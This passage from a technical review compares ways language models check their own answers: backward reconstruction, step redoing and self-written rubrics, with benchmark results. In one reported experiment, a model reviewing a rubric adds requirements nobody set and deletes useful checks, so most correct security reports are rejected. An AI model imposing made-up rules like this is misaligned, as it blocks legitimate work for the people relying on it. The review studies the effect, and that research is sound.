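The rewriting itself seems to help, although it can introduce mistakes. When the researchers instead used a plain template like FOBAR's on GSM8K problems, models repeated the original answer instead of giving the hidden number in 5.7% of responses, compared with 1.4% for the rewritten version.

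Reasoning backward through a program, from output to input, is still harder for models than predicting its output. Liu and colleagues tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5-mini, each in a stronger and a weaker version or reasoning setting. On average, the models predicted 54.2% of outputs correctly but recovered only 46.9% of inputs, even though equivalent inputs also counted as correct.

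*Constructing Reverse Thinking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 171 problems in GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME that are easier to solve backwards. GPT-5 still failed on some of them. The larger models missed cases, left assumptions unchecked and ignored constraints, but made no obvious arithmetic slips.

Earlier models were much worse at recalling facts in reverse. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 answered 79% of questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% when asked for the child of a named parent. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), GPT-4o gave the next line of a famous Chinese poem correctly 82.7% of the time, but the preceding line only 34.3% of the time. If the scheme hid "Tom Cruise" and supplied his mother's name, a right answer would often fail the check because the model couldn't recall her son.

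These tests supply right answers, so they don't measure w. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports both error rates for a backward verifier on GSM8K. Without extra training, the verifier rejected 67.8% of wrong answers and 13.4% of right ones. Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 0.866/0.322, or about 2.7, not far from Jiang's factor of 2. Because 83.1% of all the answers were right, about half of those the verifier rejected were right.

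Training on backward verification cut the share of right answers that the verifier rejected to 4.3%. But the verifier then caught only 46.3% of wrong answers, and the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right fell to about 1.8.

### Choosing a condition and ruling out answers

Wu and colleagues tried to repair some of these weaknesses with ProCo, short for progressive correction. It works as follows:

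1. The model answers the question, reasoning step by step (a method called chain of thought).
2. ProCo picks one key condition. In a math problem, an embedding model finds the sentence closest in meaning to the question, and a program takes a number from it, at random if there are several. In other problems, the language model chooses an important name or concept.
3. ProCo hides that condition, supplies the answer, and asks the model for the hidden value.
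4. A program compares numbers. For words, the model decides whether the restored value would also be acceptable.
5. If the check succeeds, ProCo returns the answer. Otherwise, the model tries again with a hint that the answer is probably not any of those already rejected.
6. The process stops when an answer passes, when the model repeats its previous answer, or after three rounds.

Choosing a key condition reduces the chance of masking an irrelevant number but doesn't eliminate it. If Dana's hours for Friday and Saturday are in the same sentence, the choice between them is random. The choice also matters more than in FOBAR, because ProCo tests the same condition in every round.

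Step 4 addresses the problem of lost information, but only when the masked part is words. One question asks who wrote *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre*, and the correct answer is B. Traven. With the title masked, the model restored *The Death Ship*, another book by Traven. An exact comparison would reject the correct answer, but ProCo prompts the model to judge whether *The Death Ship* could also fit, and the model accepts it because the author is the same.

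The model can decide that only if it already believes that Traven wrote *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre*, which is the answer it was supposed to check. Suppose the candidate were Jack London and the model restored *The Call of the Wild*. The prompt assumes that *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre* fits where the title was masked, so a model that accepted this would approve the wrong author. The repair therefore brings back much of the direct judgment that masking was meant to avoid.

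The judgment can also be loose. Another question asks what could go on top of wood, and the expected answer is "carpet". The model first answered "floor". Working backwards, it restored "ceiling", apparently because a ceiling is above a floor, and ProCo rejected the answer. It then tried "carpet", restored "floor", and accepted that as equivalent to "wood" because many floors are wooden. The model reached the expected answer, but it reversed the relation in the question along the way.

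Wu and colleagues measure their headline gains against a baseline called Self-Correct, which prompts the model to review its answer, find mistakes and revise it. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly. The last four benchmarks test factual knowledge.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Self-Correct | ProCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| AQuA | 51.3 | 48.7 | 65.2 |
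| MATH | 37.9 | 27.6 | 41.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.9 | 65.9 | 75.5 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 | 40.1 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA | 69.2 | 71.3 | 78.7 |
| WebQ | 38.2 | 39.2 | 47.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.0 | 29.0 | 33.0 |

Self-Correct is a weak baseline because it made GPT-3.5 worse on all three math benchmarks and on CommonsenseQA. ProCo beats Self-Correct by 9.6 points on CommonsenseQA, but it beats chain of thought by only 2.6. On the math benchmarks, ProCo's average lead is 14.1 points over Self-Correct and 8.7 over chain of thought.

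On the factual questions, ProCo's gain over chain of thought is larger, averaging 7.8 points. But chain of verification, a rival method in which the model writes and answers questions about its own answer, achieved more than half of that gain, finishing 3.2 points behind ProCo.

The GSM8K result is also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues report that ProCo turned wrong answers into right ones 8.2% of the time and right answers into wrong ones 2.5% of the time. If these are shares of all questions, the net gain is 5.7 points, not the 8.5 in the table. They also found that ProCo beat majority voting on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA while using fewer tokens, but the vote used only three samples, too few to show how well voting can perform.

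The gain over chain of thought is largest on AQuA, at 13.9 points. Each AQuA question has only five options, so ruling out answers could help a lot. If the check rejected every wrong answer and no right ones, a single retry that picked at random from the other four options would correct a quarter of the 48.7% that were wrong, adding 12.2 points without any better reasoning.

With a less accurate check, ruling out options can lower accuracy. If the model picks at random from the other four options, rejecting a wrong answer corrects it only a quarter of the time, while rejecting a right answer always makes it wrong. Random retries therefore raise accuracy only if more than four in five rejected answers are wrong. In *Forward versus Backward*, only about half of the answers rejected by the untrained verifier were wrong. A model that reasons again will usually do better than chance, which lowers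 the threshold, but the hint is unlikely to have produced the AQuA gain without a reasonably good check.

Results on the other benchmarks also suggest that ruling out options doesn't fully explain the gain on AQuA. The gain was only 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA, which also has five options per question, but 8.5 points on GSM8K, which has none. Wu and colleagues did not test ProCo without the hint, or with the hint given after rejecting answers at random, so we can't tell how much of the gain on AQuA came from the backward check.

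## What is gained by hiding one step of a solution and working it out again?

Masking part of the problem forces the model to reason backwards, which it often does badly. SelfCheck, the method of Miao and colleagues, lets it keep working forwards. It hides one step of a solution, has the model do that step again, and compares the two versions. Each step takes four separate calls to the model:

1. The model sees the question and the solution as far as the step in question, and describes the step's purpose in one sentence. The prompt tells it not to copy the step, since a copied result would give the original away.
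2. The model selects the sentences of the question and the earlier steps that this step directly follows from.
3. In a new prompt that contains only the purpose and the selected facts, the model does the step itself.
4. The model compares the two versions and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it, or is not directly related to it.

The check takes everything before the step as true, so it looks only for mistakes made in the step itself.

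The paper's main example is to find the area inside the curve formed by every complex number z for which the real part of 1/z is 1/6. The model wrote z as x + yi and correctly reached 6x = x² + y². It then completed the square wrongly and got (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4, a circle of radius 3/2, so its answer was 9π/4.

When SelfCheck reached the faulty step, the model described the step's purpose as completing the square to get the standard form of a circle, and selected 6x = x² + y² as the only fact needed. Starting again from that equation, it got (x − 3)² + y² = 9, a circle of radius 3. It then compared this result with the original step and found a contradiction. The true area is 9π, four times the original answer.

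The last two steps of the solution read off the radius and calculate the area. Both follow correctly from the wrong equation, so they should pass. SelfCheck can therefore show where a solution went wrong, but it doesn't correct the answer.

### Turning step checks into a score

If c is the number of contradicted steps and u the number with an unrelated result, the solution's score is

w = 2/(1 + e^(c + 0.3u)).

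A solution with no objections scores 1. The circle solution, whose only objection is one contradicted step, scores 2/(1 + e), or about 0.54. A second contradiction would lower its score to 0.24. A solution with one unrelated result and no contradictions would score 0.85. Supported steps don't raise the score, because otherwise a solution could score higher just by being longer.

An unrelated result carries a smaller penalty because a step can have more than one valid version. Miao and colleagues give the example of simplifying an equation. The same is true in formal logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* includes a test that hides parts of a proof for the model to fill in. If one step derives A from "A and B" and the next derives B, the proof is still valid with the two steps swapped. A checker that accepted only the original order would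 wrongly reject the swapped version.

SelfCheck weights each solution's vote by its score. One contradiction roughly halves a solution's vote instead of cancelling it, because the step checks are unreliable. But a repeated mistake can still win. Two solutions that reach the same wrong answer, with one contradiction each, have a combined weight of 1.08, just enough to beat a single correct solution with a perfect score.

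### Which mistakes survive the redo?

Redoing a step tests whether the model carried it out correctly, but it is a much weaker test of whether the step was the right one to take. Suppose a solution says "5 × 12 = 60, so Mia has 60 pencils left." In the second call, the model lists the facts this step follows from. An accurate list leaves out the 9 pencils given away, so the model is likely to get 60 again.

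A wrong plan can pass the check in the same way. In the problem about the discounted shirt, the faulty step adds 20% of the sale price. If the model describes that as the step's purpose, it will add the same 20% again and confirm the wrong answer of 24.

Rebuilding the whole problem has roughly the opposite strengths. It can reveal an ignored condition but misses the arithmetic errors that SelfCheck should catch.

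### How much comes from redoing the step?

Miao and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their method, using GPT-3.5 and 100 randomly chosen questions from MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math problems. Their test is the clearest direct comparison between a structured scheme and plain prompting in the early work.

| What the model did | Balanced accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
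| Judged the whole solution at once | 55.0% | |
| Judged each step, with the question and all earlier steps in view | 57.2% | 2.2 points |
| Judged each step, with only the facts it depends on in view | 63.1% | 5.9 points |
| Redid each step from those facts and compared (SelfCheck) | 66.7% | 3.6 points |

SelfCheck beat the direct question by 11.7 points, but 8.1 points came from splitting up the solution and filtering the facts. Redoing the step, the method's defining idea, added the other 3.6. Its lead over checking the step directly fell to 2.5 points when the researchers gave the direct checker a worked example.

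They take the result as support for their view that models are better at generating than at checking, but the support is thin because, with 100 questions, a difference of 3.6 points could be partly luck. Even if every version judged ten solutions per question, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and more because solutions to the same question tend to share mistakes.

The versions also differ greatly in how many calls they need. The circle solution has eight steps, so checking it takes 32 calls, plus one to list the variables, while the direct question takes only one. GPT-3.5 called most solutions correct when asked directly, so repeating that question might not have helped much, but the experiment doesn't test this.

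The gain from filtering fits the suspicion of Ling and colleagues that irrelevant material was confusing the checker.

### Does it improve the final answer?

When GPT-3.5 both solved and checked the problems, weighted voting beat majority voting on all three datasets for every number of solutions tested, up to ten. In a further test on the 100 MathQA questions, majority voting stopped improving at nine solutions and never reached the accuracy that SelfCheck achieved with fewer. So on those questions at least, more votes alone could not have produced the same gain.

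Accepting only the highest-scoring solutions raised the share that were right from 67.5% to 76.5% on GSM8K, from 59.4% to 82.2% on MathQA, and from 34.6% to 50.8% on MATH. A top score therefore multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.6, 3.2 and 2.0, respectively. These factors are informative but modest, and close to the 2 that Jiang and colleagues found for one restored number.

Miao and colleagues ran smaller experiments with GPT-4, using 500 questions from each dataset and sampling only two solutions to each question. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with majority voting, in percentage points.

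| Solver and checker | GSM8K | MathQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 checks itself | +2.8 | +5.4 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | −0.2 | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| GPT-3.5 checks GPT-4 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

The majority-voting baseline uses only two solutions, so there is no majority when they disagree. Its reported accuracies are exactly what choosing between the two at random would give, which is the average accuracy of a single solution.

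On GSM8K, GPT-4 gained nothing from checking its own work, but the much weaker GPT-3.5 improved GPT-4's answers by checking them. Miao and colleagues suggest that using a different model makes the checker's errors less like the solver's. If so, hiding the original step stopped GPT-4 from copying its mistakes but did not remove the correlated errors, because the same model was redoing the same calculation.

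That column is weak evidence on its own, because GPT-4's two solutions differed in correctness on only 41 of the 500 questions (8.2%). The loss of 0.2 points is one question, and the gain of 1.0 is five. On MathQA the two checkers were about two questions apart. On MATH the order reversed, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 by 12 questions.

Plausibly, a checker must make different mistakes from the solver and have enough skill to redo the step. GPT-3.5 had enough skill for grade-school arithmetic, but competition problems were often too hard for it. The need for different mistakes fits the cross-family results of Lu and colleagues, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both come from OpenAI and may share more errors than two unrelated models would. *Grading the Graders* goes further and argues that an answer from any other language model is external but not independent, because language models share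 the mechanisms that produce errors.

### Filtering the facts on newer models

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to the third row of the ablation. For each step, the model lists the earlier steps that the step depends on, then checks its arithmetic in isolation and its logic against only those premises, without redoing the step. A program then labels any sound step that relies on a faulty one as an inherited error.

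On GSM8K, GPT-4o's average accuracy in labelling steps rose from 68.5% when it could see everything to 79.8% with this procedure. Much of that gain is of little use for verification, because a verifier has to find an original error to reject a solution, and inherited errors follow from the original ones. In solutions with wrong answers, the share of inherited errors that GPT-4o recognized rose from 13% to 45%, but the share of original errors rose only from 48% to 55%. Llama 3.1 70B made a more useful gain, from 61% to 75% of original errors.

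Hiding a step and working it out again also led to more false alarms. On correct solutions to MATH problems, GPT-4o's accuracy on individual steps fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. If false alarms were independent, the share of correct ten-step solutions that pass without an objection would fall from 87% to 43%. This is a good reason to lower a solution's score after an objection, as SelfCheck does, instead of rejecting it.

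Some current tools still include the filtering stage. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes one that uses GPT-5 to find the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify each new step.

### Does it help to hide the original?

The last row of the ablation makes two changes at once, since the model no longer sees the original step and also switches from judging to solving. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the first change. In its experiments, Llama 65B, an early Meta model, answered questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" The model then wrote questions to check its list, answered them, and revised the list.

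The model answered the checking questions either with its list still in view or in a new prompt without the list. On 56 questions, the share of listed names that were right was 17% without a check, 29% with the list in view and 36% with it hidden. Compared with no check, hiding the list cut the average number of wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. Giving every checking question its own prompt lowered the share of right names slightly, from 36% to 32%.

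*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) suggests why models check a step less well when they can see the original. When Qwen3-8B missed an error, its written check tended to repeat the faulty step instead of recalculating it.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in stronger models. They gave seven models wrong solutions to very hard physics questions and told them, falsely, that each solution's final answer was known to be correct. In 177 cases, a model had located the first error exactly when it had no reference answer. In 98 of those cases, it accepted the solution when given the false assurance. Ordinary self-verification gives no such assurance, so the effect there should be weaker, but the experiment shows that a model can miss an error it is able to find.

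There is also evidence that the surrounding solution causes some of the mistakes. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) examined wrong answers from two versions of Qwen3-4B. A much larger model located the faulty step and, if the error was factual, rewrote the fact as a separate question. The small model answered that question correctly in nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination.

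This is encouraging for any method that takes a step out of its context, but 70% probably overestimates what SelfCheck could catch. The larger model had already found the error, so it could ask the right question. Some of the mistakes may also have been random slips that a second attempt would have fixed even with the full solution in view. A fair control would redo the same step in its original context.

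### Later methods

Newer methods use similar comparisons in training. *Do I Really Know?* trains a model to check facts with a second answer generated without access to the first, and then to revise its response. Hu and colleagues train on a comparison much like SelfCheck's, but they avoid generating each step again by comparing it with other solutions the model has already sampled. They reward each step according to whether those solutions support or contradict it.

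In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have a model redo steps to repair a solution. The model writes one step at a time. If it judges the answer wrong, it looks for the first faulty step and continues from the point just before it. They prompt the model to find the fault without solving the problem again, so it checks the steps directly, and the new steps serve only as a correction.

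In tests on eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, hiding one step and working it out again improved self-correction by 15–31% when an outside source identified the wrong answers. This gain is weak evidence about self-verification, because the models didn't have to decide which answers were wrong. Without outside help, the method matched or beat methods that rewrite the whole response.

Nobody appears to have repeated the SelfCheck ablation on models from 2025 or 2026, and the best of these check solutions directly much better than GPT-3.5 did. Yeadon and colleagues also had eight models judge whole physics solutions directly, without a reference answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached a balanced accuracy of 84.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.5%, on far harder questions than those in MathQA. The other six scored between 52.5% and 64.4%, much like GPT-3.5 in the ablation. Redoing steps may still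 help models like those six, provided they can do the steps correctly, but we can't use the gain measured on GPT-3.5 to predict how much it would help the strongest models.

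## Does it help a model to write its own rubric before grading?

Rebuilding, masking and redoing all need something definite to recover, such as a number or the result of a step. A rubric doesn't, so a model can use one to check a summary or a security report as well as a math solution. The model writes its criteria and checks a candidate answer against each one, then a program combines the results into a score or a verdict.

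If vᵢ is the credit that an answer earns on criterion i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, the usual score is

score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

TICK (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024) is an early and simple version. A model turns the requirements of a request into a checklist of yes/no questions, and a judge answers them for each candidate answer. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested TICK with equal weights, so an answer's score was the share of questions it passed.

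Designs differ in when the model writes the criteria. If it writes them before seeing any answers, as in TICK, it can't tailor them to an answer it already prefers, but they are often too general. *Support Vector Rubrics* argues that self-written criteria describe what any good answer has, such as clarity and completeness, but a judge needs criteria that separate two close candidates. If the model writes the criteria after seeing the answers, they can be more specific, but a model that already believes a wrong answer can write criteria to fit it.

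The model can answer each criterion with yes or no, or give it a grade. Grades allow partial credit, but they depend on how generous the judge is. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models score security reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as completeness, and counted only a 5 as a pass. Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. With a hand-written yes/no checklist, each model passed at least 95.8% of them.

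### How one missing criterion reverses a ranking

Suppose that one solution to Mia's problem reads "60 − 9 = 51" and another reads "5 × 12 = 60, so Mia has 60 pencils." A model grades both with a five-item rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | "60 − 9 = 51" | "5 × 12 = 60, so Mia has 60 pencils" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the 9 pencils given away | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Uses 60 as the number of pencils bought | 1 | Pass | Pass |
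| Shows the multiplication | 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Gives the answer in a full sentence | 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Ends with a single number of pencils | 1 | Pass | Pass |

The right answer scores 5/7 (0.71) and the wrong one 4/7 (0.57). Without the subtraction criterion, the ranking reverses, with the wrong answer scoring 4/4 and the right one 2/4.

The rule for combining the results matters too. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins 4/5 to 3/5 even under the full rubric, because its tidy presentation makes up for the missing subtraction. If an answer must pass every criterion, both answers fail.

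Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, deal with this by marking some criteria as essential. An answer that fails an essential criterion scores zero, however many others it passes. If subtraction is marked essential, the wrong answer scores 0 and the right one keeps its 0.71. They also use a program for the final check when a criterion concerns something definite, such as a number or a time.

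No weighting rule can make up for an essential criterion missing from the rubric. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The model's rubric covers only the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

This is a particular danger for self-verification, because a model that overlooked the nine pencils when solving the problem may also leave them out of its rubric.

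### Does a rubric beat a direct verdict?

Most experiments on rubrics use answers that other models or people wrote. They test whether rubrics improve judging in general, which is easier for a model than finding its own mistakes.

Asgari and colleagues compared rubrics with a direct verdict on two datasets with human labels. SummEdits contains summaries that do or don't agree with the original text. RAGTruth contains answers and summaries that are based on supplied documents and sometimes include invented claims. For each dataset, Opus 5.5 wrote ten general yes/no checks in order of importance. Sonnet 5.5 then judged the summaries and answers, either directly or with the first three, the first six or all ten checks. When checks were used, a summary or answer had to pass all of them.

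| Dataset and method | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits, direct verdict | 91.1% | 24.0% | 83.6% |
| SummEdits, 3 checks | 86.3% | 22.6% | 81.9% |
| SummEdits, 6 checks | 79.5% | 19.2% | 80.2% |
| SummEdits, 10 checks | 76.7% | 16.4% | 80.2% |
| RAGTruth, direct verdict | 80.6% | 11.9% | 84.4% |
| RAGTruth, 3 checks | 77.5% | 7.5% | 85.0% |
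| RAGTruth, 6 checks | 55.6% | 3.8% | 75.9% |
| RAGTruth, 10 checks | 41.2% | 5.0% | 68.1% |

The checklist had higher balanced accuracy than the direct verdict only once, by 0.6 points. It mainly made the judge stricter. Stricter judging could still help a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. On RAGTruth, acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was good by about 7 with the direct verdict, 10 with three checks and 15 with six. With ten checks, the factor fell to about 8 because the last four checks rejected many more good answers and caught no more bad ones.

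A long checklist is strict if an answer must pass every check, even when each check seems reasonable, because false alarms add up as they do when a model checks a solution step by step. One of the RAGTruth checks, which forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supported, was also too strict by itself. About half of the 40 good answers to questions failed it, because answering from several passages usually takes a little inference. When Sonnet read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it accepted 75.0% of the good answers.

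The same team also tested rubrics written for individual tasks. They created 12 imaginary cloud computing systems with known security problems, along with reports on each, some correct and some with a single flaw. When giving a direct verdict, Sonnet accepted every correct report, but also every report that left out one of the known problems.

Six hand-written checks for each system fixed this. They passed 95.8% of the correct reports and caught every flawed one. Twelve checks by Opus also caught every flawed report but passed only 4.2% of the correct ones. Opus had added requirements that nobody had set, such as a recommendation to turn off anonymous access. (The comparison favours the hand-written checks, because their author knew which problems were in each system.)

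Accepting a report even if it fails one check would help. In a related test with a shorter rubric written by Opus, this change raised the share of correct reports accepted from 5.6% to 69.4%. But it would also let through any flawed report that fails only one check.

Strictness matters less when a judge only has to choose the better of two answers, because extra requirements often count against both. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports results on RubricBench, a benchmark where guessing would score 50%. Its answer pairs are difficult, and their surface features often mislead judges.

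| Judge | Direct choice | With its own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1% | 60.3% |

The strongest judge gained nothing from writing its own rubric. The averages also hide large changes in both directions. On questions about safety, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 60.0% to 48.8% with its own rubric, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 36.3% to 50.0%. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an older experiment in which simple self-written rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct.

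Human-written rubrics raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on RubricBench to 83.1%. The model could therefore apply good criteria that it couldn't write itself. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that models wrote broadly sensible but generic criteria, and that showing a model the rubrics for similar questions improved its criteria.

### How much does the quality of the rubric matter?

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, examined why self-written rubrics help so little. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu 3 and Qwen3, to reason in writing and choose the better of two answers, using 5,000 answer pairs for each model. The original model, without this training, wrote the rubrics. It saw the question and both answers, then wrote a short analysis followed by several yes/no questions.

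The test used the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. For each pair, they measured how much one rubric changed the probability that the judge gave to the better answer:

Δ = p(better answer, with the rubric) − p(better answer, without it).

Most rubrics had almost no effect. With Tulu 3, harmful rubrics clearly outnumbered helpful ones, and with Qwen3 they were more evenly balanced.

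To find out whether the judges were ignoring the rubrics, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5. They then selected 300 pairs with at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one bad one (1 or 2).

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

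A random rubric changed accuracy by about six pairs for Tulu 3 and four for Qwen3, which could easily be chance. Good and bad rubrics had much larger effects, so the judges were clearly following them. A bad rubric lowered accuracy by about as much as a good one raised it.

The results for the good rubrics are too optimistic, though. GPT-5 saw both answers and rated each rubric partly on whether it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. Some of the gain therefore comes from selecting rubrics that led to the right verdict. A model checking its own work can't select rubrics this way unless it already knows which answer is better.

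One of the paper's examples shows how a verdict can get into a rubric. The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. The right answer is 72, from 16 and 56, and the rejected solution gave 120. One of Qwen3's criteria was whether the answer was 72 or an incorrect value such as 120.

Qwen3 had solved the problem while writing the rubric, so the judge only had to compare numbers. That works when the solution is right. A model that wrongly got 120 could write the same criterion with the numbers swapped, and the rubric would then pass that mistake on to the judge.

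Kawabata and Sugawara also tested the judges on four complete benchmarks. "Larger model's rubric" means a rubric written by Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size of the judges. C2 is Kawabata and Sugawara's own method.

| Judge and rubric | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, no rubric | 73.7% | 64.9% | 45.6% | 35.8% | 55.0% |
| Tulu 3, own rubric | 70.8% | 64.2% | 40.8% | 35.2% | 52.8% |
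| Tulu 3, larger model's rubric | 84.9% | 77.7% | 59.6% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Tulu 3, C2 | 77.2% | 65.6% | 50.7% | 39.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3, no rubric | 89.8% | 81.3% | 67.6% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3, own rubric | 90.8% | 81.3% | 69.4% | 60.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3, larger model's rubric | 91.3% | 84.6% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3, C2 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 63.5% | 78.5% |

Tulu 3's own rubrics lowered its score on all four benchmarks. Qwen3 gained 0.9 points on average, but the original Qwen3 already scored 75.0% without the extra training or a rubric, so the real benefit may be closer to half a point.

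Rubrics from the larger model, Qwen3-32B, raised Tulu 3's average by 15.4 points, by far the biggest gain in the table. But Qwen3-32B also saw both answers, so its rubrics may have favored the one it would have chosen itself. Comparing these results with Qwen3-32B's own choices would show whether the rubrics added anything.

### Training a judge to ignore bad rubrics

The C2 method trains the judge to decide whether to trust a rubric, and trains a second copy of the model to write better ones:

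1. For each training pair, the original model writes 16 rubrics.
2. The researchers measure how strongly each rubric makes the model favour the better answer, using the margin m = log p(better answer) − log p(worse answer).
3. If m₀ is the margin without a rubric, a rubric is helpful if its margin is above both 0 and m₀, and misleading if its margin is below both. They keep the strongest example of each kind.
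4. The rubric writer trains to prefer the helpful example to the misleading one.
5. The judge trains to label a rubric as helpful or misleading and then choose an answer, with a reward for getting each right.
6. In use, the judge follows a rubric that it labels helpful. Otherwise, it judges the pair again without one.

Suppose that without a rubric the model slightly favours the better answer, by a margin of 0.5. A rubric counts as helpful only if it raises the margin above 0.5, and as misleading only if it pushes the margin below 0, reversing the choice. A rubric that lowers the margin to 0.2 is neither.

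C2 raised average accuracy over the judge without rubrics by 3.3 points for Tulu 3 and 3.8 for Qwen3. It also used about 2.4 times as many tokens, so Kawabata and Sugawara matched compute on RewardBench by giving the judge without rubrics 2.5 votes for every run of C2. C2 still led by two to three points with Tulu 3 and about two with Qwen3. This is good evidence that the rubrics helped beyond the extra computation, but the gain required training both the rubric writer and the judge.

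Letting the judge reject rubrics made it much less sensitive to their quality. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu 3, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when most rubrics were good, apparently because it rejected some useful ones.

Removing parts of the method gave similar results. Going back to the untrained writer lowered scores on three benchmarks by 1.2 points with Tulu 3 and 1.5 with Qwen3, and going back to the ordinary judge lowered them by 1.8 and 2.3. Leaving the misleading examples out of the training lowered scores the most, by 3.6 and 2.8 points.

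Kawabata and Sugawara also examined 80 rubrics from the original Qwen3 and 80 from the trained writer, without knowing which was which. The share with no faults rose from 35.0% to 52.5%, and the share that missed an important requirement fell from 21.3% to 10.0%. But the share that required too much rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. This fault made Opus reject correct security reports.

### Learning to write criteria from labelled answers

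A year earlier, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached a similar conclusion in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). They had models read a question and its answers, write a set of "principles", criticize each answer and score it from 1 to 10. On a set of difficult chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 improved from 59.1% to 64.0% on the same questions, but fell from 56.1% to 55.8% on a set of instruction-following questions.

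They then kept only the GPT-4o principles that had led it to the right scores. With these, GPT-4o reached 77.8% on the chat questions and Gemma reached 68.0%. This selection required knowing the right scores, so these gains are optimistic in the same way as those from the rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly.

To make the principles useful without such a filter, Liu and colleagues trained Gemma to write them, first on examples in which its scores agreed with the known preferences. They then trained it further with a reward of 1 when it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 when it did not. This made the model more likely to write principles that led to the right choice.

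The trained model averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks when it wrote principles before grading, and 67.5% when it didn't. Repeated judgments also helped more with principles, with eight samples raising the average to 70.6%, compared with 68.0% without them. Each sample starts from different criteria, so the samples are probably less likely to repeat the same mistake. Adding a second model trained to discard poor judgments raised the result to 72.8% with 32 samples.

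Other successful methods also learn criteria from labelled answers. *Support Vector Rubrics* builds a bank of criteria from about 36,600 pairs, focusing on pairs the current criteria get wrong, and selects six for each new question. With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, up from 59.0% with its own rubrics and almost the same as with human-written ones.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the idea to images. A model explains why people preferred one image to another, and the method keeps the explanation only if a judge using it reaches the same preference. The model then merges the remaining criteria into one rubric for the whole task. GPT-5's agreement with people rose from 72.4% to 76.1% on one set of generated images, and the gains across three judges and four tests ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points.

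These results show that a model can judge better with criteria it wrote or selected itself. But people had already said which answers were better, at least for the training examples. None of these experiments supports the simpler procedure of asking an untrained model to write a rubric and then apply it.

### Can a model improve its rubric without labels?

Asgari and colleagues found that asking a model to review its rubric before using it can be harmful. Their hand-written checks passed 97% of correct security reports. After Opus added requirements, such as advice on fixing each problem, only 6% of the correct reports passed.

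Opus also removed useful checks. One rubric included a question, derived from labelled examples, about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus deleted this question as too vague, and the rubric then caught only 8–25% of the reports with unexpected omissions, down from 100%.

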